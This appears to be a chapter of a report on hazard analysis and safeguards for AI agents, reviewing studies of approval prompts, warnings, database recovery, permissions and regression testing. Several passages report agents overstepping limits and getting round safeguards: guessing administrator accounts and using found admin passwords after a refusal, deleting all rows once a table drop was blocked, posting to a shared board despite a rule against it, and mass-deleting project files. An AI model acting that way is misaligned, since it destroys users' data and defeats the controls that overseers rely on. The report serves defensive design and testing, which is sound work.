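Human reviewers can fail to block most dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

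Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own classifier. The testers also had none of their own data at risk, which may have made them careless. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found a similar pattern. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

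Better approval prompts might help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show only a raw command on one line. Anthropic's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that people engage more when asked about the whole task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action.

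Even an attentive user can only judge what the software asks about. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports tests of an attack that split a payment into small pieces, like the ten $40 refunds in the earlier example. The attack succeeded every time in these tests unless there was a limit on the total, which always stopped it.

### Warnings and instructions

Wang and colleagues tested warnings on harder cases. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm in at least two of its three main sessions. Most of these involved no attacker. They then changed one thing at a time:

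| Change | Sessions with harm, from the best model to the worst |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available, but the task does not mention it | 67% to 100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

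The 2.5% is one harmful session out of 40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The neutral note was as long as the full warning but did not mention the hazard, so the improvement came from the warning's content rather than the interruption. When the warning stated the hazard but not its consequence, 58% of Sonnet's sessions were still harmful. The two rows about safe methods cover only replications that had a safe method, and the row about rules covers only those that had a rule.

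These are strong results for a measure that takes little work, but a team has to know about a hazard before it can write the warning. A hazard analysis can identify the hazard. In the Replit replication, the agent was warned that the tests drop the live database, and a team that knows this should give the tests a separate database. Warnings are more useful for hazards outside the team's control, such as iCloud placeholders that look like complete files. Software could detect a placeholder and warn the agent that copying it will not save the document.

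Instructions were less effective in a replication of the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. Wang and colleagues ran 70 agents and withheld from half of them a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a shared board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the file listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In another run, the researchers forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so the rule may not have caused the higher rate of posting, but it did not stop most of them. Wang and colleagues advise keeping shared services out of the sandbox.

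### What decides the damage in a database?

In November 2026, Kaya and colleagues published an experiment comparing permissions with recovery. In one part, scripts made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, in four database programs, with no language model involved. In the other, six small open models worked on ordinary tasks with hidden hazards in nine database programs, over 9,468 trials. One task was to free disk space quickly. The researchers marked every fiftieth record as protected and counted a loss as permanent if the database's own recovery features could not undo it.

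In the scripted part, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and program permanently destroyed protected records without a backup, and none did with each vendor's minimum backup procedure. This was an easy test for backups, since no legitimate changes had happened between the backup and the mistake.

With the four main models and default settings, permanent loss ranged from none of 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The agents were no more careful on Cassandra, where they destroyed protected records in 62 trials, but the researchers could restore everything because Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. MySQL's figure is partly a product of the experiment, because the researchers had cleared a log that might have allowed recovery. Across models, loss ranged from 3% to 17%, so the choice of model seems to matter about as much as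 the choice of database.

Narrower permissions had mixed results. In a count that leaves out a backup copy of the orders, the number of trials with permanent loss changed as follows:

| Database | Default permissions | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Kafka | 14 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| MySQL | 31 of 432 | 29 of 432 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 of 432 | 21 of 432 |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that wipe a whole database, and the new permissions blocked those commands. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the agents could no longer delete a table but could still delete all its rows, and sometimes did so after the database rejected the command to delete the table. An analyst who had written the hazard as "the agent deletes all orders" instead of "the agent deletes the orders table" would have been more likely to notice this gap.

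The case for separating backups from live data is also strong. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under default settings, the agent destroyed only the backup copy, which the researchers had stored beside the live data. A backup that the agent's account could not access would have survived.

The experiment used models with at most 35 billion parameters and no commercial agent products, so its loss rates may not apply to the agents most companies use. Kaya and colleagues also chose several analyses after seeing the first results, including the count in the table. However, a snapshot or a withheld command works for reasons that do not depend on the model, so designers can use those findings.

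Zhong and colleagues made ordinary file changes reversible in a similar way. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deletes source files. The damage never reached the real files. The agent noticed and undid it in eight tasks but considered the changes normal in the other three, where the user would have had to spot them. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, which makes such changes easier to notice than in real work. YoloFS also has to ask before an agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone.

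### The survey of 52 incidents

In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 52 real incidents involving agents and language models, dating from March 2016 (Microsoft's chatbot Tay) to January 2026. For each, they judged from public records whether controls outside the model could have stopped the harm. They coded 40 (77%) as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's CICERO, mainly to the system's own goals.

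The 77% is probably too high an estimate of what such controls would achieve, because the coding relies on hindsight and assumes that each control works. Permission gates count as controls, for example, but Anthropic's testers let 86% of dangerous commands through such a gate. The survey also doesn't estimate how much useful work the controls would have blocked. Ng and colleagues wrote it to support their argument for controls outside the model, but they acknowledge that it shows a recurring pattern and doesn't prove what caused each incident.

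### Costs and new hazards

Safeguards can reduce the amount of useful work an agent completes, although the effect varies. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with the simulated user confirming its actions, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model waited for an answer or that the user declined a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without. The two sets of tasks differed, so these figures do not measure the effect of confirmation exactly. A safeguard may even reduce the user's effort. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate.

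Separation needs upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own configuration. Users may also switch off a safeguard that gets in their way. In one case from Zhong and colleagues, a user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

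An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. In one of the database tasks, agents that lacked permission to delete a table tried to guess administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials, but none of the guesses worked. Across all tasks with narrower permissions, the main models saw a working administrator password in 106 trials and used it in 24. A team that removes a permission should therefore check what other credentials the agent could find.

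The Department of Defense warns that a measure designed for only one discipline may create hazards in others. Safeguards for the calendar agent can also create hazards. If the team holds every email for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it, Bob may hear about the move too late. If the user must confirm each email but is in a meeting all morning, nobody hears about the move. The analyst should add each safeguard to the control structure and ask the same questions about it as about any other command.

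### From a finding to a test

Once a model exists, an entry in the analysis can become a test. The procedure that Wang and colleagues used for incidents works just as well for a hazard that has not yet caused one. For the disclosure, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Build a calendar in which a private medical appointment clashes with Bob's meeting.
2. Make a control copy that differs only in the appointment, which now has a harmless title that Bob may see.
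3. Write a program that searches the emails actually sent for the private details.
4. Run a deliberately careless script to confirm that the disclosure is possible in the first calendar and not in the control.
5. Run the real agent many times in both, with and without the proposed safeguard.

Step three is the hardest, because the agent might write "a clinic visit" instead of the appointment's title. A text search for the title would miss that, so a person or a second model may have to read the emails.

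The team also needs more runs than it might expect. According to Wang and colleagues, 30 runs without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of about 11%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 independent runs without harm, because the chance of seeing no harm in 300 runs at a 1% rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Repeating the tests on a new model is cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that running their whole collection on one model costs between $0.54 and $47. They also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and obtained results for 63 replications. The model caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set. A vendor can also use such a rerun to find regressions, which are harms that the new model causes and its predecessors did not.

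### When to reopen the analysis

Rerunning tests catches only the hazards that somebody has already listed, so some changes should send the team back to the analysis. The Department of Defense's standard includes a task for reviewing proposed engineering changes, reports of deficiencies, and accidents. For an agent, at least four events call for such a review:

| Event | What to redo | Calendar example |
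|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Add its commands to the table and check what data could reach it | The agent gets a tool that posts to the company chat |
| A new model | Keep the table of unsafe commands, but review the causes and rerun all tests | The new model writes longer and friendlier emails |
| A wider permission | Look again at every entry whose context included the old limit | The agent may now edit colleagues' calendars |
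| An assumption found false | Revisit every entry that someone left out or considered unlikely because of it | Bob's assistant turns out to read all his email |

A team may not notice these events unless software checks for them. In one rebuilt attack, a tool's description changes after the user has approved the tool. When the software recorded the approval under the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions. When it stored a hash of the description (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) and compared it at every call, harm followed in none of 16. The same comparison could alert the analyst that a tool has changed since the analysis.

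Permissions are harder to track because users widen them themselves. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A team that assumed users would see a prompt before every risky command would need to collect these settings from them to learn that this was no longer true.
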